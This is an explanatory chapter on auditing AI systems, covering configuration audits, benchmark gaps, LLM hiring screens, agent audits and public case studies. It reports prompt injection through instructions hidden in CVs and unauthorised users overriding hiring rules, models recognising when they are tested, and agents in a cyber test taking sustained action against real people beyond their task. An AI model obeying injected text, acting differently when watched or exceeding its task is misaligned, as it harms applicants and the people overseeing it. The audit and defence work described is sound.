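The city hospital could use one language model to summarise doctors' letters, answer patients' questions and draft the staff rota. The company that trained the model did not build it specifically for any of these jobs, so an auditor has no single intended purpose to judge it against. The hospital chooses the purpose, along with the model's instructions, tools, permissions and users. The auditor has to audit the configuration, which is the model together with these choices.

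Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two clinical advice systems built on the same model. One passes each question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. If a doctor asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers at once, while the other won't commit itself until it has the missing facts. Testing the model alone can't distinguish the two systems. In their notation:

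*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

A system's behaviour in use can depend on the model, its scaffolding (the instructions, memory, tools and screens around the model) and its context, including the users and their supervision. Tests of the model can't determine that behaviour unless the scaffolding and context are fixed or make no difference.

### Recording the configuration

The auditor should start with an inventory. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) recommends listing a system's tools, what its access keys give it access to, its memory, the systems it can change and anyone who can delegate work to it. The auditor then compares the list with the organisation's login and network settings. The inventory should describe the configuration in force when the system ran, because a safety rule in the manual has no effect if it was never loaded.

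The developer's documentation won't cover most of this. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that NIST's draft documentation templates cover datasets and models but leave whole systems to future work, so the templates have no set place to describe an approval step.

A single file of instructions can change how well an AI system performs a task. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", reusable sets of instructions that an AI system loads for a particular kind of task. They kept the model, task and software the same and changed only the skill. In 125 cases, the system failed a task that it completed without the skill or with a similar one. In another 182, it succeeded but used more computing and time, at least one of which more than doubled. In most of the failures, the skill looked relevant but led the system to get a required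 part of the task wrong or leave it out.

These counts don't give a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for failures among thousands of possible comparisons. Chance differences between runs may also explain some of the failures. But the counts are a good reason to retest a system whenever somebody adds a skill.

### Three layers of audit

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) proposes separate audits of the developer, the model and each application. All three need independent auditors, but with different levels of access.

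| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, responsibilities and risk management | Staff, internal documents and training records | Intended and prohibited uses, and a record of how the developer built the model |
| Model | Performance, robustness and leakage of private training data, before anyone adapts the model | The model and its training data | Known limitations, for people who build applications |
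| Application | The legality, purpose and effects of a product that uses the model | Usually black-box access, sometimes input data | Logs of outputs and failures, for the developer |

An application audit has two parts. In a functionality audit, the auditor asks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical, and whether it fits the uses the model's developer intended. In an impact audit, the auditor ignores the design and purpose and measures what the product does to different users, groups and the environment. For the letter summaries, the functionality audit would check whether the hospital may send patients' letters to the supplier and whether the supplier allows medical use. The impact audit would count the follow-up appointments that family doctors missed after reading a summary.

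Suppose the model auditors find that the model often leaves out facts from the middle of long letters. The application auditor then checks whether the hospital splits long letters into parts. If the hospital later reports from its logs that the model also misreads scanned tables, the developer should add this to its documentation. At the next governance audit, the auditors check whether anyone at the developer reads such reports and acts on them.

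Some critics would audit only the applications, because harm depends so much on how a model is used. Mökander and colleagues reply that some risks are easier to deal with earlier, such as those in the training data, which a hospital using the model can't inspect.

A bigger weakness is that the governance layer covers only the model's developer. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits for organisations that build applications, but left them out to keep the scheme practical. Yet at the Dutch probation service, which was a deployer, nobody was clearly responsible for testing. For a system that can seriously harm people, the auditor should examine the deployer's management too.

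### Dividing responsibility

A developer can't predict every use of a general-purpose model, but Mökander and colleagues hold it responsible for reasonably foreseeable risks at the stages it controls. Suppose a summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. Who should have prevented this depends on what the auditor finds:

| Finding | Who should have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The developer's tests had revealed such omissions, but its documentation did not mention them | Developer |
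| The documentation warned of omissions, but the hospital added no check | Hospital |
| The hospital had limited summaries to 50 words | Hospital |
| The developer replaced the model without the notice promised in the contract | Developer |
| Neither had tested letters of that length, although both knew the hospital would use them | Both |

A court might divide legal liability differently. To find the cause, the auditor can rerun the letter through the system many times, changing one thing at a time. If the allergy reappears when the auditor removes the word limit, but not when they restore the old model, the hospital's instruction is the likely cause.

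### What alignment benchmarks leave out

Developers often cite benchmark scores as evidence that a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend. There are doubts about these benchmarks' construct validity, and Vishwarupe and colleagues also argue that most of them test single responses and can't support claims about a system in use. They examined 16 benchmarks, chosen for their influence or relevance, and scored each from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured) on eight dimensions.

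| Dimension | What a benchmark would have to test | Benchmarks scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Whether the system clarifies a vague request | 1 |
| Steerability | Whether the user can control how it reaches an answer | 0 |
| Verification support | Whether it helps the user check the answer | 0 |
| Retention | Whether it keeps track of earlier turns | 4 |
| Grounding | Whether it and the user keep a shared understanding | 2 |
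| Repair burden | How much work the user must do to correct misunderstandings | 1 |
| Personalisation | Whether it adapts to facts about the user | 1 |
| Workflow realism | Whether the task resembles real work, with its rules and authority | 1 |

All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on verification support, and only one scored above 0 on steerability. No benchmark scored 2 on more than three dimensions. Realistic data did not guarantee a realistic test. One benchmark drew on more than a million real conversations but graded only single responses.

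Two outside coders did the scoring, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.87 out of 1. This is good evidence that they applied the rubric consistently, but not that it contains the right dimensions. Vishwarupe and colleagues based the rubric mainly on research into how people interact with computers, and they accept that a rubric from another field would produce a different audit.

They also tested whether scaffolding matters, using 180 conversations with three models in four set-ups. One set-up instructed the model to help the user verify its answer. With this instruction, Claude Opus 4.7's score for verification support rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in every set-up, and Llama 4 Scout changed little and did best as a plain chatbot. With about 15 conversations for each combination, the test could have missed small effects. The coders rated transcripts, so it's also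 unclear whether real users would have caught more errors. Still, a hospital that changes its model should not assume that its old instructions will work.

Defenders of model-level tests say the tests are cheap and repeatable, and allow fair comparisons between companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that comparison matters and suggest testing every model in the same few set-ups. Another objection is that companies already measure their live products, but their figures for clicks and returning users show whether a product serves the company, and an answer can be popular even if nobody can check it.

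### Why models still need their own tests

Some abilities are dangerous whatever a particular deployer does. If a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, the hospital's careful instructions protect only its own system. Other people can use the same model elsewhere, and a thief could run a stolen copy without safeguards. The hospital also lacks the expertise and security to test for such abilities. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the UK government had spent two years testing leading models for abilities in cyber security, biology, chemistry and autonomous behaviour.

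Scaffolding also affects these tests, because a model can do more with better tools. If a model fails at a dangerous task with poor tools, that is weak evidence that it can't do the task. A tester looking for dangerous abilities should therefore use the strongest set-up that a determined misuser could build, while the hospital should test the set-up its staff will use.

Recent models often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use. Monitoring models after release may not make up for this, because the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

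### Language models in hiring

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) measured how much configuration affects a model that screens job applicants. They took 14 Indian job descriptions, from software engineer to surgeon, and had a language model write a CV for each with exactly the required qualifications. They made 14 more versions of each CV by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, which gave 210 CVs in total. Four models assessed each CV 20 times.

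The researchers asked for judgements in six forms: pass or fail, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of four. The form of the question changed the results considerably. The table shows for how many of the 14 jobs a model's average judgement fell after the researchers removed three required qualifications from the CV.

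| Model | Pass or fail | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 14 |

For one software job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 for the weaker CV, but it still passed that CV every time. The cut-off score that best matched a model's pass-or-fail decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so an employer that changed models but kept its old cut-off could shortlist very different people.

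When comparing two candidates, all four models favoured the CV shown second. Nemotron and DeepSeek picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. An auditor can detect this fault by running each pair in both orders.

Roy and colleagues found that Indian surnames associated with caste had no significant overall effect. In a parallel test with names common among different American ethnic groups, only Nemotron's scores differed significantly, in 29 comparisons. An employer therefore can't rely on a bias test of another model or of names from another country.

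The researchers also tested who could influence a decision. In one test, an unauthorised user told the model to drop a mandatory requirement and shortlist the candidate. When their instructions contained only the hiring rule, the models complied about 65% of the time. Instructions about who could make exceptions cut this rate to 6%. Marking the user's text so that the model could distinguish it from the employer's rules reduced the rate to about 1%. With both protections, three of the four models still obeyed authorised users every time.

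Instructions hidden in CVs were harder to stop. Without added protection, three models often followed them. A warning combined with marked text greatly reduced this for MiniMax and DeepSeek, but Nemotron kept following them.

Successful attacks also damaged the record that a reviewer would use to find them. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a decision, the model's assessment or reasons contained a new inconsistency. In one example, the model changed a qualification from "not met" to "met". An auditor should therefore compare a sample of these records with the original CVs.

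Roy and colleagues conclude that an organisation should judge readiness for a particular configuration and "scope of delegation", meaning the judgements it hands to the model. An employer could let the model assess qualifications but set the selection rule and decide on exceptions itself. A written approval might read: "This model, with version 4 of our instructions, may list the evidence for each required qualification on software engineers' CVs. It may not reject or rank candidates, or waive a requirement." The approval would lapse if anyone changed the model, instructions, form of output, screening rule or permissions.

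Even a narrow task delegated to a model needs testing. When the researchers asked for a checklist, DeepSeek detected 87% of the missing required qualifications, but MiniMax detected only 26%, so it would be a very unreliable checker for an employer.

The study used invented CVs and a fixed set of attacks, so real applicants may find more effective attacks. Experts agreed with the intended order of the CVs in about 80% of their judgements, so some of the "right" answers are debatable. Like many audits of hiring tools, the study also didn't test whether high-scoring candidates do the job well.

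### Auditing an agent

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, such as sending messages or changing records, often without a person approving each one. The auditor has to check these actions as well as anything the agent writes. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five questions an audit must be able to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted.

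Suppose the city hospital gives an agent access to its booking system. The agent reads patients' replies to reminder texts and moves their appointments. Before launch, the hospital writes down what the agent may do, what it must never do and when it must stop.

| Type | Rule | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Move an appointment to a free slot when the patient asks | Each change, matched with that patient's message | Booking system and text-message service |
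| Permitted | Send the patient a standard confirmation | Recipient and wording of every message | Text-message service |
| Forbidden | Put two patients in one slot | A search for shared slots, and attempts to create one in a test copy | Booking system |
| Forbidden | Open clinical notes | The agent's permissions and the log of who opened each file | Medical records system |
| Forbidden | Follow a patient's instructions about somebody else's appointment | Responses to planted messages in a test copy | Auditor |
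| Stop | Get a clerk's approval before cancelling without a new date | An earlier approval that names the patient and appointment | Hospital's login system |
| Stop | Pass any message that mentions symptoms to a nurse | Planted messages, and a random sample of real ones that a nurse reads | Auditor and nurse |
| Stop | Make no more changes after a clerk presses "stop" | A timed drill during a busy period | Booking system |

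An auditor can check permissions for evidence of what the agent could do and logs for evidence of what it did, but needs tests for situations that have not come up yet. If the auditor plants 60 messages about symptoms and the agent forwards all of them, it could still miss up to about 5% of such messages, by the same rule of thumb as in the software comparison (3 divided by 60). Logs alone cannot establish whether the agent followed the rule about forwarding symptoms, because somebody has to judge whether "I feel a bit off" describes a symptom.

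The auditor should run these tests on a copy of the booking system with invented patients and no connection to the real text-message service. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that during one of the institute's cyber security tests, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task required. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its evaluation work.

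After launch, the hospital might claim that "a clerk approves every cancellation". Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A better version would be: "For every appointment the agent cancelled in March without a new date, the login system has a record that a clerk approved the cancellation first, as version 3 of our policy requires."

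Suppose the booking system shows 40 such cancellations under the agent's account, and 37 have matching approvals. The auditor looks into the other three:

- **No approval.** A clerk clicked "yes" in the agent's chat window, but the login system's complete log contains no approval. This cancellation broke the policy.
- **Lost records.** The login system's log for that hour is missing. The auditor can't tell whether a clerk approved the cancellation, and should report the missing log as a separate fault.
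- **Unknown sender.** The cancellation is in the booking system but not in the agent's log. Clerks sometimes use the same account, so the auditor can't tell who cancelled the appointment.

The first case alone contradicts the hospital's claim. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match all 40 cancellations and show that none had bypassed the booking system's records. Zhao calls cases like the other two, where a missing record prevents a verdict, "undecidable".

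An agent's own log isn't enough for an audit, even if it is digitally signed. A signature can show that somebody altered an entry, but not that the agent never wrote one. Zhao cites an experiment in which tamper-proofing on an agent system's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside the system caught all 28.

Zhao's example, about an agent that emails a company's documents, is also invented, and nobody has yet measured how well the method works with real agents. Adopting it before launch is still sensible, because the hospital can then easily give the agent a separate account and keep the approval log where the agent can't change it.

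### Outside audits of frontier developers

A hospital can audit its own agent, but it can't inspect the company that trained the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts inspect companies whose models are at most a year behind the best. The auditors would use confidential information to verify each company's safety and security claims. They would also judge its practices against regulations and the best practice in the industry as well as its own policies, because a company could follow a weak safety policy perfectly.

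The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm or be stolen before the company releases it.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

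They also want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire when one stops being true, since a model or its safeguards can change within days. Several of the authors work for organisations that test or insure AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, but an expiry condition would be useful in any audit.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. Illinois also requires annual independent audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California has ordered work on standards for auditors and created a public register of them. Only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits there, so auditors working in the state should check whether the law's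 definition covers them. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors.

Other proposals would go beyond these laws. California's proposed Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. OpenAI has backed a separate plan to require outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

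These laws won't make the audits easier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) expects outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that it is still very difficult to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure, or to foresee how people will use a system in different settings. An audit of the developer can give the hospital evidence about security and dangerous abilities, provided the audit covers the version the hospital runs. The hospital still needs to test the model on its own letters to find out whether the model leaves allergies out of summaries.

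## Reporting the findings and getting them acted on

After testing, the auditor has to report the results to someone who can change the system or switch it off. That person may know little about statistics and may not want bad news, so the report has to be clear enough to act on and precise enough for another auditor to check.

### Writing a finding

Suppose the auditor tests the appointments model at the country clinic and writes: "The model performs poorly in rural settings, which raises concerns about reliability. Management should consider improving its accuracy."

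The clinic's manager can't tell from this how good the model was or how good it needed to be. The phrase "rural settings" is also too broad, since the records come from one clinic. The advice is worse, because the model's accuracy at the clinic is 89% and a model that never flagged anybody would score 98%.

A better version uses the same test results:

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | At least one in three of the model's flags must be right. The manager agreed to this limit before the test. |
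| Evidence | The current version scored 1,000 past appointments and flagged 110. Patients missed 12 of those 110 (11%). |
| Cause | Patients miss 2% of appointments here, compared with 10% at the city hospital that built the model. The model wrongly flags 10% of kept appointments, so false flags greatly outnumber correct ones. |
| Consequence | The receptionist would make about nine calls for each missed appointment that the model catches, and would have to leave the front desk to make them. |
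| Severity | Moderate. The calls would waste staff time, but a needless reminder does patients little harm. |
| Confidence | High. The 95% interval for the share of correct flags runs from about 6% to 18%, far below one in three. |
| Not examined | Whether reminder calls prevent missed appointments, and how the model performs in school holidays. |
| Recommendation | Don't install the model. Send every family a text message instead. The manager should reply within 30 days. |

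The cause matters because it determines the remedy. If the model had failed because the clinic measures "notice" from the doctor's referral, a programmer could fix it in a day. An auditor who only suspects a cause should say so, and try to confirm it by changing that one thing and rerunning the test.

Auditors should rate severity and confidence separately. The model also met the clinic's other requirement, to catch half of all missed appointments, but the sample contained only 20 of them, so the auditor should report a pass with low confidence. Weak evidence that a booking agent ignores messages about chest pain is more urgent because the harm could be severe, and the hospital should investigate at once. A single "medium" rating would hide the difference between these two cases.

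Diakopoulos argues that auditors should report what they did not examine, because strong audits are open about their scope, thresholds and data limits. Auditors are often tempted to leave this out because it makes the work look incomplete, but an organisation will find it harder to dispute what the results mean if it sees fewer weaknesses in the method. For the same reason, the auditor should show the organisation a draft, correct any factual errors and print its reply next to the finding.

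### A finding about the US tax agency

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the watchdog for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), published a finding with most of these parts. Targeted News Service gives the report's title as "Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices" and its date as 24 September 2026. The criteria came from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI.

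*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that one of five AI uses had documents describing how staff had tested it, and the other four had none. The documents were missing because managers "did not prioritize documenting or standardizing" their checks on data for high-impact models. The inspector warned that this could lead to inaccurate or biased outputs, financial losses and damage to the agency's reputation.

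IRS managers said they had checked the data, and the inspector accepted that checks had taken place. The finding is therefore about missing records and doesn't show that the agency skipped its checks or made a wrong decision about anybody's tax. The inspector's "80 percent" also sounds more general than "4 of 5", and an auditor with so few cases should give the count.

The stated cause doesn't explain why managers gave documentation a low priority. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office's audit of the IRS, suggests one possible reason. It found that staff cuts had left the agency without enough skilled employees to support or develop AI tools. If the same shortage explains the missing documents, a new procedure won't help much until someone has time to follow it.

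The IRS agreed to adopt and document standard checks, and said it had already done so. It also promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems already in use, with a target of November 2026. The response is good on paper, but the inspector still needs to verify it, for instance by picking several other AI uses next year and asking for their test records. Some of those cases should come from outside the agency's own list. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS has hundreds of uses for AI and that GAO found its inventory incomplete.

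### Choosing between stopping, repairing, restricting and accepting

After reading the findings, the person responsible for the system has four main choices.

| Decision | When it is suitable | What to put in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The purpose is unlawful, impossible or unacceptable, or the system is doing serious harm that nobody can quickly repair | Who switches it off, what replaces it, and how to help people it has already harmed |
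| Repair | The purpose is sound and the auditor has found a cause that developers can fix | The test that the repaired version must pass, the deadline, and whether the system runs in the meantime |
| Restrict the use | The system works for some people or tasks, and staff can easily tell which | The permitted conditions, and how software or staff will enforce them |
| Accept with monitoring | The system meets its criteria, and staff could notice and reverse any remaining errors | The limits that would trigger a new decision |

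Accepting with monitoring is the easiest choice to abuse because it lets an organisation carry on as before. It is reasonable for a model that sends reminder calls, but it would not have been for Michigan's fraud system, since people could lose their homes before the monthly figures came out.

A project with a flawed purpose needs a different remedy from one that is badly built. American Airlines built SABRE to favour its own flights, so better programming would only have made it favour them more reliably. Engineers also cannot fix a system whose task is impossible, such as inferring criminality from faces.

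The hospital's double-booking plan is less clear-cut, because a more accurate model would cause fewer clashes. But the hospital would still have chosen to give away some patients' slots instead of helping them attend. The remedy is to go back to phoning those patients. Engineers can't make that decision, so the auditor should address the finding to whoever approved the double-booking.

Some faults can be mistaken for failures of purpose. The US health algorithm had a reasonable goal, and its manufacturer could repair it by changing the target variable. A useful test is to imagine that the system predicted its intended concept perfectly for everyone. If the project would still be objectionable, the fault is in its purpose.

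Even a good repair applies only to future cases. Someone also has to find the people who received a wrong result and review what happened to them. This requires the old inputs, scores and software, so the auditor should ask the organisation to preserve them before it installs the new version.

### Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud, tested it on real applications and then abandoned it. The Netherlands had good reason to be cautious. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts how an algorithm had played a leading role in a scandal in which tens of thousands of families were falsely accused of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned. The journalists had also found that an algorithm in Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and how well they spoke Dutch.

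Amsterdam's Smart Check model labelled applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not. It learned from past cases and used 15 data points about each application. The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register describes a pilot from April to July 2023, in which the model labelled each new application and an employee from the enforcement department checked the label. At the end of the pilot, the city would decide whether this way of working was better for its citizens.

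Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city piloted and then abandoned an AI system for welfare applications. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them leading to a rejected application, but the pilot mostly produced more investigations. The developers had tried to remove bias from an earlier version, but the pilot was biased in the opposite direction.

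The result suggests that a fairness correction may fail in use if developers have tested it only on old records. A correction changes how a model treats the people in its training data, and new applicants may differ from them. Even the pilot couldn't show how many dishonest applicants the model had missed.

The pilot worked as a decision process, though. It had an end date and an aim that it could visibly fail to meet, and the city stopped when it failed. "Better for Amsterdam citizens" is too vague to be a good criterion on its own, since a city official and a welfare applicant could easily disagree about it. A drop in investigations is a clearer criterion because anyone can count them.

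### The cost of withdrawing a system

Withdrawing a system also has drawbacks. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions, stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. The Netherlands Court of Audit points out in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that stopping an algorithm leaves civil servants with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse. The Dutch probation service raised a similar concern before it suspended OxRec.

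An auditor can sometimes estimate the effect of withdrawing a model. In the earlier example of the benefits agency, officers using the fraud model caught 160 frauds in 10,000 claims and investigated 980 honest claimants. Officers without it caught 60 and investigated 440. Withdrawing the model would therefore let 100 more frauds through and spare 540 honest people an investigation. The two effects balance when investigating an honest claimant does 100/540, or about 0.19, times as much harm as catching a fraud does good. This corresponds to a *t* of about 16%, where *t* is the chance of fraud at which an investigation becomes worthwhile. If the agency has agreed on a higher *t*, it should withdraw the model even though more fraud will go undetected.

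This comparison applies only if the officers can still do the work. After several years with a model, an agency may have fewer staff, and those who remain may have had little practice at judging claims alone. The auditor should check that officers can work without the model before recommending a suspension, and the agency should test this at least once a year. But when a harmful system is hard to switch off, the organisation is partly responsible, and the difficulty is a poor excuse for leaving the system on indefinitely.

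### The Dutch government's algorithms

In the same 2022 audit, the Court of Audit tested nine algorithms against a framework of basic requirements it had developed the year before. Six failed to meet all the requirements, and three met them all: one that assesses whether drivers are medically fit, one that matches traffic fines to number plates, and one that checks benefit payments.

| Organisation | What the algorithm helps to do | Main shortcomings |
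|---|---|---|
| Police | Forecast where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Support the migration service's work | Outsourced, with no agreement on who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assess the quality of passport photographs | Outsourced in the same way; no means of verifying the results; no assessment of data protection |
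| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Award COVID-19 support to businesses | Weak IT controls |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assess state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

The most common fault, found in six of the nine organisations, was not knowing which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Anyone with that access could corrupt the data, and no test of the model's accuracy would have revealed the problem.

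Fewer than two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms may be this bad, because the auditors deliberately picked ones with high risks and a large effect on citizens. They mostly found missing safeguards, and did not count people harmed by wrong decisions. For example, the identity office couldn't verify its photograph checks, which could lead to discrimination, but the audit doesn't establish that it has.

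The Netherlands Court of Audit recommended written agreements with suppliers, better IT controls and regular checks for bias. The state secretary for digitisation, a junior minister, took action immediately and promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The police and the migration service were less cooperative. The court called their responses particularly worrying because they seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions, and it asked the minister responsible for both to make them address the risks. A promise from one part of a government doesn't commit the rest of it, so an auditor should get a reply from each organisation that has to make a change.

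In a wider study in 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about all their AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, of which 167 were still experiments. The Court found that for more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. For 35% of the systems in use, they didn't know whether the system was meeting expectations, sometimes because nobody had set goals beforehand. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the public algorithm register.

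About two-thirds of the systems mainly supported internal work, such as transcribing speech, so a missing risk assessment will often matter little. But the organisations rated the risks themselves, and the Court saw an incentive for them to choose a low rating because EU law places extra duties on high-risk systems. An auditor should therefore include some "minimal risk" systems in any sample.

The organisations had also ended 141 systems. They reported that 82 of these (58%) had worked as well as expected or better, and that they ended some because they lacked the capacity to develop them further. A list of discontinued projects is therefore poor evidence that an organisation stops systems that fail.

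The 2024 survey covered different systems and questions, so it can't show whether the six organisations from 2022 had fixed their faults. It does suggest that a critical audit of nine algorithms had not made basic checks routine across the government.

### New York's bias-audit law in practice

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to pay for an independent bias audit each year, post the results online and notify applicants. The law is meant to help applicants avoid unfair tools, which would give employers and vendors a reason to improve them.

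*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a check made about five months after the law took effect. Acting as job seekers, 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. If two companies use the same software and only one gives the score more weight than any other factor, only that company needs an audit. Others may use no such tool, have never heard of the law, or have hidden the report deep in their website. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot identify the ones that don't.

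The law also has no pass mark. It lets an employer publish an audit showing that its tool selects one group half as often as another and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, so employers have a reason not to publish a bad result, which could help somebody sue them. The fines under this law run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

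Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Employers' freedom to decide what to publish could produce this result even if many tools fell below the threshold. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools, and 60 have ratios above 0.8 and 40 below. If 30 of the 60 publish their results but only two of the 40 do, then 30 of the 32 public audits (94%) will show ratios above 0.8, even though 40% of the tools fall below it.

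Later research was no more encouraging. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the public audits under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, with great difficulty. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners about how the law was working. It concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it fails to define key terms clearly.

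In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and checked compliance. The breaches are only "possible" because the auditors faced some of the same uncertainty as the students. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the agency had not looked very hard at the same companies.

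The New York City agency that enforces Local Law 144 had relied mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has committed to most of the state audit's recommendations.

### Can an audit make a bad system look good?

Critics worry that audits can protect the organisations they are supposed to hold to account. A company can commission a narrow audit that leaves out the worst features of its system, pass it and advertise the result. Diakopoulos quotes a warning by Birhane and colleagues that "some societal impacts of AI are not amenable to audits", for example because they appear only over a long period. He also cites Costanza-Chock and colleagues, and Raji and Buolamwini, who point out that an audit only produces information. Regulators, courts or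 citizens have to use that information before anyone is held to account.

Lam and colleagues, who themselves sell audits, report that most auditors publish neither their methods nor their results, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. They argue that such audits become "toothless" because the company faces no pressure to change. The public then has to trust the auditor instead of the company, and someone else has to check the auditor's work. In New York, for example, auditors check the tools, a city agency checks that employers hire auditors, the state checks the agency, and academic researchers check the audits.

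The critics' best evidence also comes from New York. An employer there can truthfully say that its tool has had an independent bias audit, even if the tool is useless at predicting who will do the job well. But the evidence doesn't show that audits made applicants or regulators trust bad tools more, and most applicants probably never saw an audit.

Public, independent work has sometimes led to changes. After Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in the US health algorithm, its manufacturer worked with them on a new prediction target that greatly reduced the bias. The Dutch probation service suspended OxRec on the day the Inspectorate's report came out. The timing suggests that publication mattered, although the government says officers first needed new working arrangements.

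These successes are a small sample, and a favourable one, because audits that nobody acts on rarely become well known. An organisation's response is also weaker evidence that an audit worked than an improvement in people's lives would be. The health algorithm's manufacturer measured the bias again after changing the target, but nobody has shown that Dutch courts receive better advice without OxRec.

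The critics are right about audits whose scope the client chooses and whose results the client can hide, but their argument is much weaker against an audit with public criteria, published results and an authority that can demand a reply. The Netherlands Court of Audit has most of these advantages, since it chooses its own subjects and reports to parliament, but the police still resisted.

An auditor can also make the results harder to misuse by controlling how the organisation describes them. The contract could forbid the organisation to call a system "audited" or "certified fair" unless it adds a short statement whose wording the auditor has approved. The statement for the hospital's model might read: "In March 2026 an independent auditor tested version 2 for choosing which adult outpatients to phone. It met five of six criteria and failed the one on patients who need an interpreter. The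 auditor did not test it for any other use. This result lapses after two years, or sooner if the hospital changes the model."
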